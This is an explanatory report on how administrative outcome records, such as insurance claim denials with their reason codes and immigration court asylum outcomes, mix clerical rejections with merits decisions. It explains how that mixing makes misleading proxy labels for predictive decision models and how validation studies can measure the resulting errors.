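# When administrative outcome records make misleading training labels for decision models

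## How a decision becomes a record and then a training label

Administrative outcome records are an organization's records of how each of its cases ended. Insurers mark claims as paid or denied, courts mark suits as dismissed or decided, and benefit agencies, patent offices and lenders record similar outcomes for applications. The category recorded for a case is its *disposition*. Organizations keep these records chiefly to pay bills, notify applicants and answer auditors. But the records are also plentiful and already sorted by outcome, so they appeal to people who build predictive models. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, find that decision systems built on historical data are used in criminal justice, health care, education, social services and finance.

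A decision model learns from past cases. Its developers give it a description of each case (the patient's age, the procedure, the clinic) and a *label*, the answer it should learn to reproduce. They test it by comparing its predictions with the labels of cases they held back from training, so a fault in the labels affects both training and testing.

A common fault in administrative records is that one disposition covers different events. An insurer may refuse to pay for a scan because its physician read the file and concluded that the patient did not need it. This is a *merits denial* (or *substantive denial*), in which a person or a rule judges that the case fails the substantive test. The insurer may also refuse a claim for the same scan because the form lacks a birth date. This is a *clerical rejection*, a refusal for a reason of form, such as a missing document, a duplicate, a late filing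 or a coding error, with no judgment on the substance. The insurer may record both claims as "denied".

### One claim and its checks

Suppose a clinic scans a patient's knee and bills the insurer. Before paying, the insurer runs the claim through a series of checks called *edits*. Software runs most of them and sometimes sets a claim aside for a person to review. If the claim fails a check, the insurer records the outcome with a *reason code* that explains it. American insurers take these codes from a standard list, X12's *Claim Adjustment Reason Codes*. The table shows a simplified sequence of checks with a typical code for each failure.

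| Check | Typical reason code on failure | Kind of refusal | Questions left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the form complete? | 16, missing information or billing error | Clerical | All the later ones |
| Is the patient enrolled? | 31, patient not identifiable as insured; 27, coverage had ended | Clerical if the name is wrong, merits if the person has no cover | Duplicate, coverage, medical necessity |
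| Is it a duplicate? | 18, exact duplicate | Clerical | Coverage, medical necessity |
| Does the plan cover the service? | 96, non-covered charge | Merits | Medical necessity |
| Was it medically necessary? | 50, not deemed a medical necessity | Merits | None |

The first check that a claim fails usually determines its code, because the insurer has no reason to continue. A question is *not reached* if an earlier check ended the case before anyone decided it. Code 16 on the knee scan means that the form was defective. It doesn't indicate whether the patient needed the scan.

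The order of the checks varies by payer. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, tells states in its *Medicaid NCCI Technical Guidance Manual* (2026) to screen claims for required information, enrollment and duplicates before applying the national coding checks. States may choose whether to run most checks on coverage and medical necessity before or after the coding checks. If a claim has both a coding defect and a medical one, one state's system can therefore record the coding reason while another's records the medical reason. One type of coding check refuses payment for a service because the state has paid the same provider for a related service that day. If, for any reason, the related service is itself not payable, the state must bypass the check.

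Claims for care the patient needed can also fail coding checks. For many procedures, CMS sets a maximum number of units that a provider may bill on one line of a claim, and a clinic that bills one unit too many gets nothing for the whole line. CMS describes these limits as coding edits, not medical-necessity edits. A provider can get the refusal overturned on appeal by showing that the services were necessary.

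Whether a refusal is a decision on the merits also depends on which substantive test is at issue. If a plan excludes knee scans, refusing one is a merits denial under the coverage rules, but it is not a judgment about whether the patient needed the scan. For a model meant to predict medical necessity, a denial of an excluded service can be as misleading a label as a denial for a missing birth date.

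*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy research organization KFF, gives an example that involves several of these steps. A clinic submits a claim with the patient's name misspelled, and the insurer refuses it because it cannot identify the patient. The clinic corrects the name and resubmits the claim. This time the insurer refuses it because the plan does not cover the service. The data that insurers report to CMS count the two reasons separately and do not link either one to the claim.

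The example also shows why we can't assume that a claim rejected for a clerical error would otherwise have been approved. This claim had a second defect that the first refusal hid, but another claim with the same misspelling might have had no other defect. After the first refusal the two records look the same, and only a further decision could distinguish them. KFF says that insurers "may file denial reasons sequentially" and so fail to capture every reason that applies, but it gives no figure for how common this is.

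Even when an insurer finds several defects in a claim, someone has to choose the category. The Massachusetts Office of Patient Protection's *Chapter 52 of Acts of 2016 Claim Denial Reporting Requirements* (2025) tells insurers to count such a claim once, and to prefer lack of authorization, medical necessity or experimental treatment over any other reason. So a scan that was both miscoded and unnecessary counts as unnecessary in the state's figures. A system that stops checking at the first failure would probably record the same scan as miscoded. The Massachusetts rule cannot fully correct for this, because it only ranks reasons the insurer has already found.

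### From reason code to 0 or 1

The reason code is translated from the insurer's own numbered software checks, which are often far more specific than the standard list. New Jersey's Medicaid program publishes its conversion table, NJMMIS's *Encounter Edit Codes/HIPAA Edit Codes Translation* (2026), in which more than twenty internal checks become code 16, including those for an invalid birth date, a missing surgery date and a service that ends before it starts. A supplementary remark code preserves some of the detail, if whoever extracts the data keeps that column. Some translations lose the meaning altogether. For example, the internal check for doula visits above the limit becomes the code for a diagnosis inconsistent with the procedure.

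A researcher or developer then receives the records in a file called a data extract. In claims from Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, one outcome field has for most of its history held a single character for each billed line. ResDAC, a center that helps researchers use Medicare data, lists the field's values: A for allowed, C for non-covered care, I for invalid data, M for a duplicate, N for medically unnecessary, O for other, and many more for bills that another insurer should have paid.

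In the last step, a developer who wants a yes-or-no outcome writes a rule such as "A becomes 0, everything else becomes 1". The unnecessary scan, the duplicate, the bad date and the bill that belonged to another insurer now all have the value 1. This 0/1 value is a *proxy label*, a recorded value that developers use in training or testing in place of the *target*, the judgment or fact they want the model to predict. A proxy label is a *mixed label* when one of its values covers both merits denials and clerical rejections. The developer could have avoided the mixing here because the letter N was still in the file. If the extract had held only "paid" and "denied", the developer could not have separated the two groups.

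Insurers use X12's reason codes to explain any difference between the amount billed and the amount paid, so a paid claim may carry code 1 for the patient's deductible or code 45 for a price above the agreed fee. A developer who treats every reason code as a denial will label paid claims as denied. Code 133 means that a decision is still pending, so it doesn't record an outcome.

Labels also depend on what counts as one record. In the data behind the Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *Evidence of Administrative Complexity* (2026), a claim that an insurer denied and then paid after the provider resubmitted it can appear as one denied claim and one paid claim with no link between them. A training set built from such data would include the same patient, scan and clinic twice, once labeled denied and once labeled paid. KFF's denial rates use each claim's final status, so a claim that is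 corrected and then paid does not count as denied. But if the provider files a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one, the original still counts as a denial.

Medicare does not count some failed claims as denials. According to *Incomplete or Invalid Claims Processing Terminology*, guidance from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims under contract, a claim returned as unprocessable does not meet the criteria for being a claim and "is not denied". CMS uses a standard remark, MA130, to tell the provider that it cannot appeal and should send a new claim. Noridian's *Reminder* (2009) gives code 16 as the easiest way for suppliers to recognize a rejected claim. Massachusetts insurers, by contrast, report incomplete claims as a category of denial. A claim with a missing birth date can therefore count as a denial in one dataset but not in another, and a developer who pools the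 two will have labels that differ for no medical reason.

### What the label stands in for

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem. It distinguishes the target Y*, which the human decision-maker cares about but nobody observes directly, from Y, the proxy in the data. A hospital may care about medical need but have records of medical costs, and a court may care about reoffending but have records of re-arrest. The paper identifies five sources of "target variable bias". The mixed label is a case of *outcome measurement error*, a systematic difference between Y* and Y. The other four (intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding) arise where the decision itself influences the outcome.

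Under Guerdan and colleagues' framework, choosing a field as the label means adopting a theory of how the record relates to the target, even if the developer never writes it down. Testing on held-back cases cannot check that theory, because those cases carry the same proxy. Developers can therefore build a model that predicts "denied" very well and still not know how well it judges medical necessity. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what worries remain. For an insurer's denials, such a model would predict every denial caused by a missing birth date but would still be a poor judge of who needs a scan.

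*Label noise* is any difference between the proxy label and the target. It is *class-conditional* if its rate depends only on the true class, for instance if clinics fill out the form incorrectly for one necessary scan in twenty, regardless of the clinic or patient. It is *feature-dependent* if the rate also varies with the characteristics of the case, for instance if small clinics without billing staff make most of the mistakes. A model can learn feature-dependent errors. If clinic size is among its inputs, it can come to associate small clinics with unnecessary care.

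Measuring the noise in a record requires comparing it with a better source, usually a case file that a trained reviewer has read. This *reference standard* is imperfect too, since reviewers disagree and files have gaps. Such comparisons commonly report a code's *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of records with the code for which it is correct, and its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that have the code. If 100 claims are coded as medically unnecessary and reviewers agree with 90 of them, the PPV is 90 percent. If the full set of claims contained 180 unnecessary scans, the code found half of them, so its sensitivity is 50 percent. Codes that depend on a late check can easily have high PPV and low sensitivity, because many claims never reach that check.

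### Other ways a label can go wrong

A mixed label is easy to confuse with a recording error. A clerk who presses "denied" instead of "paid" makes a false entry, and if such slips are random, they are unrelated to the clinic or the patient. But the entry for the scan with the missing birth date is accurate. The insurer did refuse the claim, so an audit of data entry would find nothing to correct.

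A label can mix clerical rejections with merits denials without anyone having made a prejudiced judgment. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of arrest data, where police tend to concentrate on poorer neighborhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. Each arrest may be recorded accurately, and the bias comes from the human choices behind it. A clerical rejection may involve no judgment of the person, but the effect can be the same. If clerical rejections fall more heavily on patients of underfunded clinics, a label that counts them as merits denials will be biased against those patients, even if no one intended it.

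With *selective labels*, some outcomes are missing. A court can see whether a defendant is re-arrested while on bail only if a judge granted bail, and for some children, a child welfare agency can see whether they end up in foster care only if it took up their cases. With a mixed label, every claim has an outcome, but the outcomes record different kinds of decisions, such as clerical rejections and judgments of medical necessity. If a developer deletes every clerical rejection to fix this, the mixed label becomes a selective one, because the insurer judges medical necessity only for claims that pass the earlier checks, and those claims may not resemble the rest.

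A mixed label can still be useful. KFF mentions new tools that predict whether an insurer will pay a claim. A billing office that wants to catch errors before submitting a claim needs to predict payment itself, including refusals over a misspelled name. The same labels become misleading when someone uses the model to decide whether care was necessary, or cites its agreement with past denials as proof that it decides well. How serious the problem is depends on how many of the denials are clerical, whether they cluster among particular people or providers, and whether the model's inputs let it learn the pattern.

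## Counts of denials by recorded reason

Regulators in several fields require organizations to count their denials by reason. These counts give a first idea of what share of denials were decided on the merits, which varies widely. About one in forty denials of private insurance claims in Massachusetts rests on a medical judgment. For hospital claims to Medicare for one type of cancer test, most denials with a recorded reason cite the diagnosis or medical necessity.

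### Private insurance claims

Insurers that sell fully insured plans in Massachusetts reported 45.9 million claim lines (a line is one billed service) for care given in 2024 and denied 20.4 percent of them. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission published a breakdown of the denials by recorded reason. The last column of the table shows each figure divided by 20.4 percent.

| Recorded reason | Share of all lines | Share of denied lines |
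|---|---|---|
| Other administrative | 11.7% | 57% |
| Incomplete claim or coding error | 3.0% | 15% |
| Patient, provider or service not covered | 2.7% | 13% |
| Duplicate claim or coverage | 1.9% | 9% |
| No prior authorization or referral | 0.6% | 3% |
| Not medically necessary, or experimental | 0.5% | 2% |

The commission treats duplicates, incomplete claims, coding errors and "other administrative" refusals as administrative because they involve no clinical decision. Together they made up 16.6 percent of all lines in 2024, or about four denials in five. Their share of all lines was 15.8 percent in 2022 and 16.7 percent in 2023. If a developer used "denied" in these data as the label for unnecessary care, about 39 of every 40 positive examples would be lines that the insurer had refused for some other reason.

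The commission writes that clinical reasons account for no more than 1 percent of any insurer's denials, but in its own chart they account for half a percent of all lines, or about 2.5 percent of denials. The 1 percent figure would make sense as a share of claims. The way insurers choose among several reasons for a denial doesn't explain the small clinical share, since the state tells them to prefer a clinical one.

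The largest category, "Other administrative", is vague. It mostly covers late filing, missing documentation and services that the provider should have billed separately. Some of these denials may be closely related to the merits of the claim. For example, if an insurer asks for medical records to judge whether a scan was necessary and the clinic never sends them, the insurer can record the denial as a documentation problem.

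The mix of categories also varies widely among insurers. For medical and surgical services billed by doctors and other professionals, around 90 percent of the denials at United Healthcare and at Mass General Brigham's health plan were "other administrative". At Fallon, almost 80 percent were incomplete claims or coding errors. Clinics in the same state are unlikely to make such different mistakes depending on which insurer they bill. The state gives insurers detailed instructions for sorting every X12 code into a category, so much of the gap probably arises earlier, in each insurer's billing rules and in the codes its software assigns. A model trained on pooled data could learn to tell the insurers apart without learning anything more about the care.

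Denial rates and reasons also vary by type of service. Insurers denied 23 percent of lines for hospital outpatient care and 10 percent of those for professional mental health care. Administrative reasons accounted for 80 percent of denials for professional medical and surgical services and 67 percent for mental health. So treating "denied" as a denial on the merits produces more label errors for some services than for others, which makes the error feature-dependent.

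Resubmission inflates these counts. Suppose, for illustration, that clinics bill for 1,000 services. Insurers reject 190 of the claims for clerical errors, pay them after the clinics correct and resubmit them, and refuse another 10 on the merits. The tally would then show 1,190 claims and 200 denials, a denial rate of 17 percent, although insurers ultimately refused to pay for only 1 percent of the services. The real number of resubmissions is unknown because the Massachusetts data do not link corrected claims to the originals. The commission warns that its figures do not measure how many patients went without coverage.

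A claim rejected under a clerical code might also have failed on clinical grounds. Massachusetts insurers paid 79.6 percent of lines and refused 0.5 percent on clinical grounds, so about 0.6 percent of the lines with either outcome failed the clinical test. If the administratively rejected lines would have failed at the same rate, hidden clinical failures would make up roughly another 0.1 percent of all lines, and the recorded figure would be nearly right. If they were ten times as likely to fail, hidden failures would make up about 1 percent of all lines, twice the recorded figure. The counts don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Even the 0.6 percent includes only the failures that insurers found, and they may pay many lines without reviewing whether the care was needed.

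Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, have a similar denial rate but a different mix of reasons. Insurers there denied 85 million of 451 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19 percent, according to KFF. Of the denial reasons they reported for in-network claims, 36 percent were "other", 25 percent administrative, 13 percent an excluded service, 9 percent a missing prior authorization or referral, and 5 percent medical necessity. The administrative share could be between 25 and 61 percent, depending on what insurers put under "other".

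These percentages are shares of recorded reasons, not of claims. One claim can contribute several reasons, as the claim with the misspelled name did, even if the insurer eventually paid it. The 19 percent denial rate is based on each claim's final status, so we can't take 5 percent of 85 million to get the number of claims finally refused for medical necessity.

Some insurers' reported reasons differ greatly from the average. Lack of prior authorization or referral made up 97 percent of the reasons reported by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, and medical necessity made up 38 percent at Molina Healthcare of Mississippi. KFF suggests one cause is that insurers that require prior approval for more kinds of care make more of their medical judgments before treatment, so they have fewer to make when the bill arrives.

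Neither the Massachusetts nor the marketplace data include requests for prior authorization, and insurers refuse many of those. KFF counts 4.1 million full or partial refusals in 2024 by Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that serve more than half of Medicare's members. A file of paid and denied claims is therefore a poor place to look for clinical refusals, and a low clinical share among denied claims doesn't show that insurers seldom refuse care on clinical grounds. The denial reason "no prior authorization" is also ambiguous, because the clinic may have forgotten to ask, or may have asked, been turned down on the merits, and treated the patient anyway.

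The two tallies also define administrative denials differently. The federal form lists claims from an unapproved provider under administrative reasons, while Massachusetts groups claims from a provider the plan does not cover with coverage refusals. Part of the difference between 25 percent and 80 percent could come from definitions like these, and part from the federal "other" category. A developer can't assume "administrative" means the same thing in two datasets without reading the instructions for both.

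### Medicare claims

Clerical rejections can be a small minority of denials for expensive care with its own coverage rules. *Claim Denials for Cancer-Related Next-Generation Sequencing in Medicare* (Kang, Odouard and Gresenz, 2025) covers tests that read many of a tumor's genes at once. Its 20 percent sample of people in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had 29,919 claims for these tests between 2016 and 2021, and Medicare denied 23.3 percent of them. The data contain only final claims, with earlier adjustments resolved, so they avoid much of the double counting in the Massachusetts data.

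The recorded reasons depended on who sent the bill. Every denied claim from independent laboratories and doctors' offices had a reason code, but 43 percent of the codes were "other". Of denied hospital claims, 84.3 percent had some information on the reason. The most common reason was "diagnosis" (67.3 percent), followed by medical necessity (18.1 percent) and non-covered charges (5.1 percent). Administrative errors made up a small share.

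Even these more specific codes are hard to interpret. A denial coded "diagnosis" might be on the merits, because Medicare does not cover the test for the patient's type of cancer, or clerical, because the hospital entered the wrong diagnosis on the form. Kang and colleagues could not tell how Medicare's contractors used the category, or whether "diagnosis" and "medical necessity" both reflect a judgment of medical necessity.

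The main recorded reason for hospital denials also changed after March 2018, when Medicare introduced a national coverage policy for the tests. Before then, 66.1 percent of hospital denials cited medical necessity, and afterwards 77.2 percent cited the diagnosis. The grounds for refusal may have changed, since the new policy listed the cancers and stages that qualified, or contractors may have moved the same refusals to a different code. A developer who used only the medical necessity code as the label would have captured about two-thirds of the hospital denials from before the policy but less than a quarter of the later ones.

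The denial rate rose from 16.8 percent before the policy to 27.4 percent after Medicare extended it in 2020. Kang and colleagues found no rise in administrative denials at hospitals and suggest that the increase may come from disputes over medical necessity. That seems plausible for hospitals, but they account for only 2,460 of the 6,967 denials. The rate rose most steeply at independent laboratories, from 22.6 to 37.3 percent between the last two periods, and the recorded reason there is often "other".

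Researchers with an insurer's internal records can better identify denials for medical necessity. *Coverage Denials* (2022), a study in *Health Affairs*, did this using one large Medicare Advantage insurer's claims from 2014 to 2019. The insurer denied 1.4 percent of services on these grounds, accounting for 0.68 percent of spending, or 0.81 denials per member per year. The 1.4 percent is nearly three times the share of claim lines denied for clinical reasons in Massachusetts, though the patients were older and the insurer could apply both Medicare's rules and its own.

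Jagmin, Verbrugge, Newhouse and their co-authors (2021) wrote in an earlier abstract that such basic facts were missing because denials "are not identifiable in standard research datasets". Kang and colleagues found denial codes in traditional Medicare claims, so this can't be true of every Medicare file. But for some providers 43 percent of the codes are "other", so the field does little to separate clerical rejections from merits denials.

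### Asylum applications

American immigration courts record more outcomes for asylum applications than "granted" and "denied". The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the part of the Justice Department that runs these courts, publishes the counts in *Asylum Decisions* (2025). It covers the years up to fiscal 2025, the latest full year, which ended on September 30, 2025. The two rates at the bottom of the table are calculated from its figures.

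| Outcome | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 32,384 | 26,545 |
| Denied | 38,526 | 82,263 |
| Abandoned | 18,436 | 51,446 |
| Not adjudicated | 145,670 | 78,107 |
| Withdrawn | 14,455 | 15,088 |
| Administratively closed | 20,703 | 13,835 |
| **All outcomes** | 270,174 | 267,284 |
| Grants ÷ (grants + denials) | 45.7% | 24.4% |
| Grants ÷ all outcomes | 12.0% | 9.9% |

In fiscal 2025, judges granted asylum in 24.4 percent of the cases they either granted or denied, and in 9.9 percent of all the cases in the table. The choice of denominator also changes the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the grant rate fell by almost half as a share of cases granted or denied, but by only about a sixth as a share of all cases, because denials more than doubled while the "not adjudicated" category shrank. Between 2020 and 2025, the first rate fell only slightly, from 26.0 to 24.4 percent,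 while the second fell by about half, from 19.1 to 9.9 percent.

If a developer labeled every outcome except a grant as a refusal, there would be 240,739 refusals for fiscal 2025. Courts recorded only about a third of these as denials, and the rest cover very different events.

"Not adjudicated" is the largest of these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Asylum Process in Immigration Courts and Selected Trends* (2025) concludes that it likely includes cases that a judge dismissed or terminated. A judge may do this because the government failed to file the charging document or no longer considers the person a priority for deportation, and the person may then be able to stay in the country. A judge may also end a case because the person has obtained another lawful status and has less need of asylum. But the government has also reportedly dropped cases to put people into *expedited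 removal*, a faster process without a court hearing. People whose cases have this code may therefore be allowed to stay or be quickly deported.

Most "abandoned" applications seem to come from missed hearings. A judge must generally order a person removed *in absentia* if they miss a hearing after receiving written notice. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Asylum Applicant In Absentia Removal Orders* (2026) counts 50,151 such orders against asylum applicants in fiscal 2025, close to the 51,446 abandoned applications, and the two figures move together in most earlier years. The rest may come from people who missed a filing deadline.

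A missed hearing doesn't always mean that the applicant gave up. In an account below Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), the immigration lawyer who writes the blog describes a former client who came to court on June 5, the date on his notice, and learned that the court had moved the hearing to an earlier date and had already ordered him deported. One case can't show how often this happens, but a court's mistake and an applicant's decision not to appear can lead to the same entry in the record.

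*Administrative closure* temporarily takes a case off the judge's active list, often while another agency considers a different application. EOIR does not count these cases as completed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2025 Immigration Court Data*, 2026). Leaving them out of the wide count raises the 2025 grant rate from 9.9 to 10.5 percent.

The codes have changed. According to a footnote to the asylum table in *Adjudication Statistics* (2024), the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) created the "not adjudicated" code and switched off an older code, "other", in May 2019. That edition shows 5,587 "other" outcomes and only 9 "not adjudicated" ones for fiscal 2017. The 2025 edition shows 5,719 "not adjudicated" outcomes for the same year and has no "other" column, so EOIR appears to have merged them. A developer who combined an old extract with a new one would see one category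 disappear and another jump, with no change in what judges did.

#### The dispute over the right denominator

In *About the Data on Asylum* (2022), TRAC, a research group that obtains the courts' case records through freedom-of-information requests, objects to the wide count. TRAC counts only applications that a judge granted or denied. It says EOIR did the same until late 2018, when the agency began including applications closed for reasons other than the merits. TRAC calls the new rates "very misleading", partly because a person whose asylum application is closed may win the right to stay on other grounds.

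The wide rate measures the share of applications leaving the docket that end in asylum, which might be useful to a planner estimating how many people will receive it. TRAC's count is closer to the target for a model meant to judge whether a person qualifies as a refugee, but it leaves out people whose claims no judge ruled on, and they may differ from the rest.

Unlike TRAC, EOIR counts only a case's first completion, so it misses decisions in cases that return to the court. TRAC compared successive monthly copies of the agency's database and found that 17,706 asylum applications had disappeared between fiscal 2019 and 2022. In more than 50,000 pending cases, the database had stopped tracking an application, for example when the case moved to another court. TRAC could restore those applications from older entries, but a training set drawn from a single month's copy would miss them.

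Published grant rates for 2026 vary just as much. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports 5.5 percent granted and 94.1 percent denied in June, with the rest receiving another form of protection. The White House has cited 7 percent. *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, by the journalists Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen, reports a national rate of 2.1 percent, down from 8.8 percent. A rate as low as 2.1 percent would fit a denominator that includes cases closed without a ruling, and 8.8 percent is close to the wide count's 9.9 percent for fiscal 2025.

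### Asylum denials without a hearing

Even the "denied" row no longer contains only cases decided after a full hearing. To *pretermit* an application is to end it before the hearing at which the applicant would testify. When a judge agrees to pretermit, the application is denied, according to *Motions to Pretermit in Immigration Court* by the Center for Gender and Refugee Studies, which advises asylum lawyers and is suing the government over some of these denials. Government lawyers filed 60 motions to pretermit in January 2025 and more than 17,000 in January 2026.

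EOIR's table has no row for pretermitted applications. They are most likely counted as denials, since that is their legal result, but EOIR has published no coding rule that would settle this. If they are counted as denials, they are also included in TRAC's figures, which are meant to cover rulings on the merits.

*Fighting for a Day in Court* (Neilson, Méndez and Arellano, 2025) sets out the three main grounds for pretermission for lawyers. Some of these grounds lead to clerical rejections and others to merits denials.

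*An incomplete form.* In March 2025 the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from these courts, held that applicants must give "a specific substantive answer" to every question on the form. The applicant in that case had filed four versions. On the first three, the answer about feared harm was "Gangs are after me. They have machetes to kill me." The judge found them incomplete, and the board agreed. The fourth described two threats, without dates, and the board accepted it. The man's fear was the same in all four versions, so the refusal was a clerical rejection, though a judge who finds an answer too thin may be close to judging the claim itself. Federal rules also require officials to return an incomplete form so that the applicant can fix it, and to treat it as complete if they have not returned it within 30 days. Under that procedure a thin form would be returned, like an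 unprocessable Medicare claim, and would produce no denial.

*No case on the facts alleged.* In September 2025 the board allowed judges to refuse an application without a full hearing if the facts alleged, viewed in the light most favorable to the applicant, would not qualify the person for protection. This is a merits denial because the judge applies the legal test, though to a written summary. Neilson and colleagues say that judges have refused thousands of applications on this basis, often without a government motion, so counting motions understates the practice.

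The United States has agreements under which it can send asylum seekers to countries such as Honduras or Uganda to apply there. In October 2025 the board told judges to consider whether such an agreement bars a claim before considering its merits. If it does, the judge doesn't decide whether the applicant faces persecution at home. Judges have ended more than 30,600 cases under these agreements since August 2025, according to *Trump Administration Using Secretive Safe Third Country Deals to Slam the Door*, a release from Human Rights First, an advocacy group that opposes the agreements. For comparison, TRAC counted between 13,000 and just over 14,000 asylum decisions a month in spring 2026.

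An older rule has a similar effect. People who crossed the southern border between May 2023 and May 2025 without an appointment are, with rare exceptions, ineligible for asylum, though they can still seek more limited protection. According to Asylumist, no published data separate denials under this rule or the third-country agreements from other denials. The lawyer gives no count but believes from experience that these denials make up a large share, and that an applicant affected by neither policy, such as someone who arrived on a visa, probably has a much better chance than the overall rate implies.

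Refusals without a hearing do not explain the whole fall in grants. TRAC reports that 279 judges were fired or resigned in fiscal 2025 and 2026, about 38 percent of the number serving at the end of 2024. Even among the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021–2026, three-quarters denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021. This suggests judges have become stricter on the merits, but they also gained wider powers to refuse cases early, and the counts do not separate the two effects.

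Most of this growth came after the end of fiscal 2025, so the 24.4 percent in the table is probably less affected than the monthly rates for 2026. If a model were trained on decisions up to 2024 and tested on those from 2026, the "denied" label would have different meanings in the training and test data.

### Benefits and mortgages

Medicaid agencies report people they find ineligible separately from people whose coverage they end for procedural reasons, usually because a renewal form never came back or a document was missing. When states resumed regular eligibility checks in 2023, after a pause during the pandemic, most removals were procedural. Some of the people removed this way had found other insurance and had no reason to return the form, while others still qualified. The procedural count includes both groups, so it can't serve as a count of wrongful removals or of ineligible people.

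Social Security disability insurance divides its denials into *technical* and *medical*, but these categories don't match the distinction between clerical rejections and merits denials. The agency issues a technical denial on nonmedical grounds, often because the applicant has not worked long enough or recently enough in jobs covered by the program. The law makes that work record a condition of the benefit, so the denial is on the merits even though nobody has assessed the person's health. Medical denials include some cases where the applicant did not supply enough evidence or did not cooperate, for instance by missing an examination the agency had arranged. If a developer kept only the medical denials as examples of people who are able to work, some of those people would be included because they missed an examination.

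Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, American mortgage lenders can report an incomplete application in two ways. "Credit application incomplete" is one of the standard reasons for a denial, alongside reasons such as credit history and too much debt for the applicant's income. "File closed for incompleteness" is a separate outcome for when the applicant has not replied in time to a written request for missing information. If the lender then also sends a formal notice refusing the loan because the application is incomplete, the official commentary on the rules lets it report either a denial or a closed file. Two lenders can therefore report different outcomes for applications they handled the same way.

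## Checking the record against the case file and on appeal

Even a perfect count of the codes that insurers and courts entered, as tallied by regulators, doesn't show whether those codes were right. Checking that requires going back to individual cases. Researchers read the case files, and an agency occasionally decides its old cases again. Appeals also review cases, but only those that somebody contests.

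### How a validation study works

In a *validation study*, researchers draw a sample of records, have trained reviewers read each record's case file, and compare the reviewers' verdicts with the codes. Every record falls into one cell of a two-by-two table. Suppose an insurer has refused 1,000 claims, 50 of them with the code for "medically unnecessary", and reviewers read all 1,000 files.

| | Reviewers say unnecessary | Reviewers say necessary | Total |
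|---|---|---|---|
| Coded unnecessary | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Any other code | 105 | 845 | 950 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The top row gives a PPV of 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. The first column gives a sensitivity of 45 out of 150, or 30 percent. The second column gives the *specificity*, the share of necessary claims without the code, which is 845 out of 850, or 99 percent.

Reading 1,000 files takes a lot of work, so researchers may read only the 50 with the code. They would get the PPV right, but the second row, for files without the code, would be blank, and they couldn't calculate sensitivity. If that row held 5 and 945 instead of 105 and 845, the sensitivity would be 90 percent, but the 50 files they read would be the same.

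As a compromise, researchers can also read a sample of the files in the second row. If reviewers read 190 of the 950 files, one in five, and find 21 unnecessary claims, the researchers multiply by five to estimate 105 in the whole row. This estimate is rough. From sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 65 and 145, and the sensitivity between 24 and 41 percent. The rarer the condition is among uncoded records, the more files reviewers must read to find any cases.

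Many researchers measure only positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are correct. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies that used codes and notes in health records to identify transgender and gender-diverse patients. Eleven reported only PPV, seven did a fuller validation, and two did none. The reviewers attribute the reliance on PPV to the time and expense of reading charts. Chart review typically costs $100 per case, according to *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* (Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2025).

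Three of the 20 studies used health records of US veterans. One used chart review and reported only PPV, which was 83 percent. Another compared diagnosis codes with self-reports from 1.5 million veterans and found a PPV of 48 percent and a sensitivity of 34 percent. The two studies used different algorithms and reference standards, so the gap between their results doesn't measure what chart review missed, but a study that measures only PPV can't detect low sensitivity.

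### Diagnosis codes checked against medical notes

Researchers seem to have validated the diagnosis codes on claims far more often than the reason codes on denials, though both exist to get a bill settled.

Thyroid eye disease is an inflammation around the eyes that affects some people with Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. It doesn't have its own diagnosis code, so researchers working from claims must infer it from other codes. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Development of Claims-Based Algorithms for Identifying Thyroid Eye Disease*, linked claims to an eye registry for 92,150 patients and tested six rules for doing this. The most balanced of the stricter rules required one claim for an overactive thyroid and one for a related eye condition, at any time. Of the patients it flagged, 86.7 percent had the disease (its PPV). It found 33.4 percent of the 66,396 patients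 whose notes confirmed the disease (its sensitivity) and missed about 44,000.

The PPV is less impressive than it looks because 72 percent of the patients in the linked data had the disease, so a rule that flagged everyone would have had a PPV of 72 percent. PPV depends on how common the condition is, but sensitivity and specificity don't necessarily. If the original rule kept its sensitivity and its 86.8 percent specificity in a population where one patient in ten had the disease, its PPV would be about 22 percent. A developer who takes a PPV from a published study should check what share of the study's patients had the condition.

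Ma and colleagues also trained machine learning models on more than 4,000 diagnosis and procedure codes, using the registry's classification as the label. One model had a sensitivity of 49.3 percent and a specificity of 77.2 percent. The loosest of the six rules, which required only an eye symptom, had about the same sensitivity but a specificity of 59.9 percent. Another model reached a PPV of 89.8 percent at a sensitivity of 28.5 percent. Better labels helped, but no setting they reported came close to finding most patients with few false alarms. This suggests that claims lack much of the information in the notes.

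The reference standard in this study was software that read doctors' notes. In an earlier test, about one in ten of the cases it confirmed were false. If the error rate was the same here, removing the false cases could raise the rule's sensitivity to at most 37 percent, so these errors can't explain the low sensitivity.

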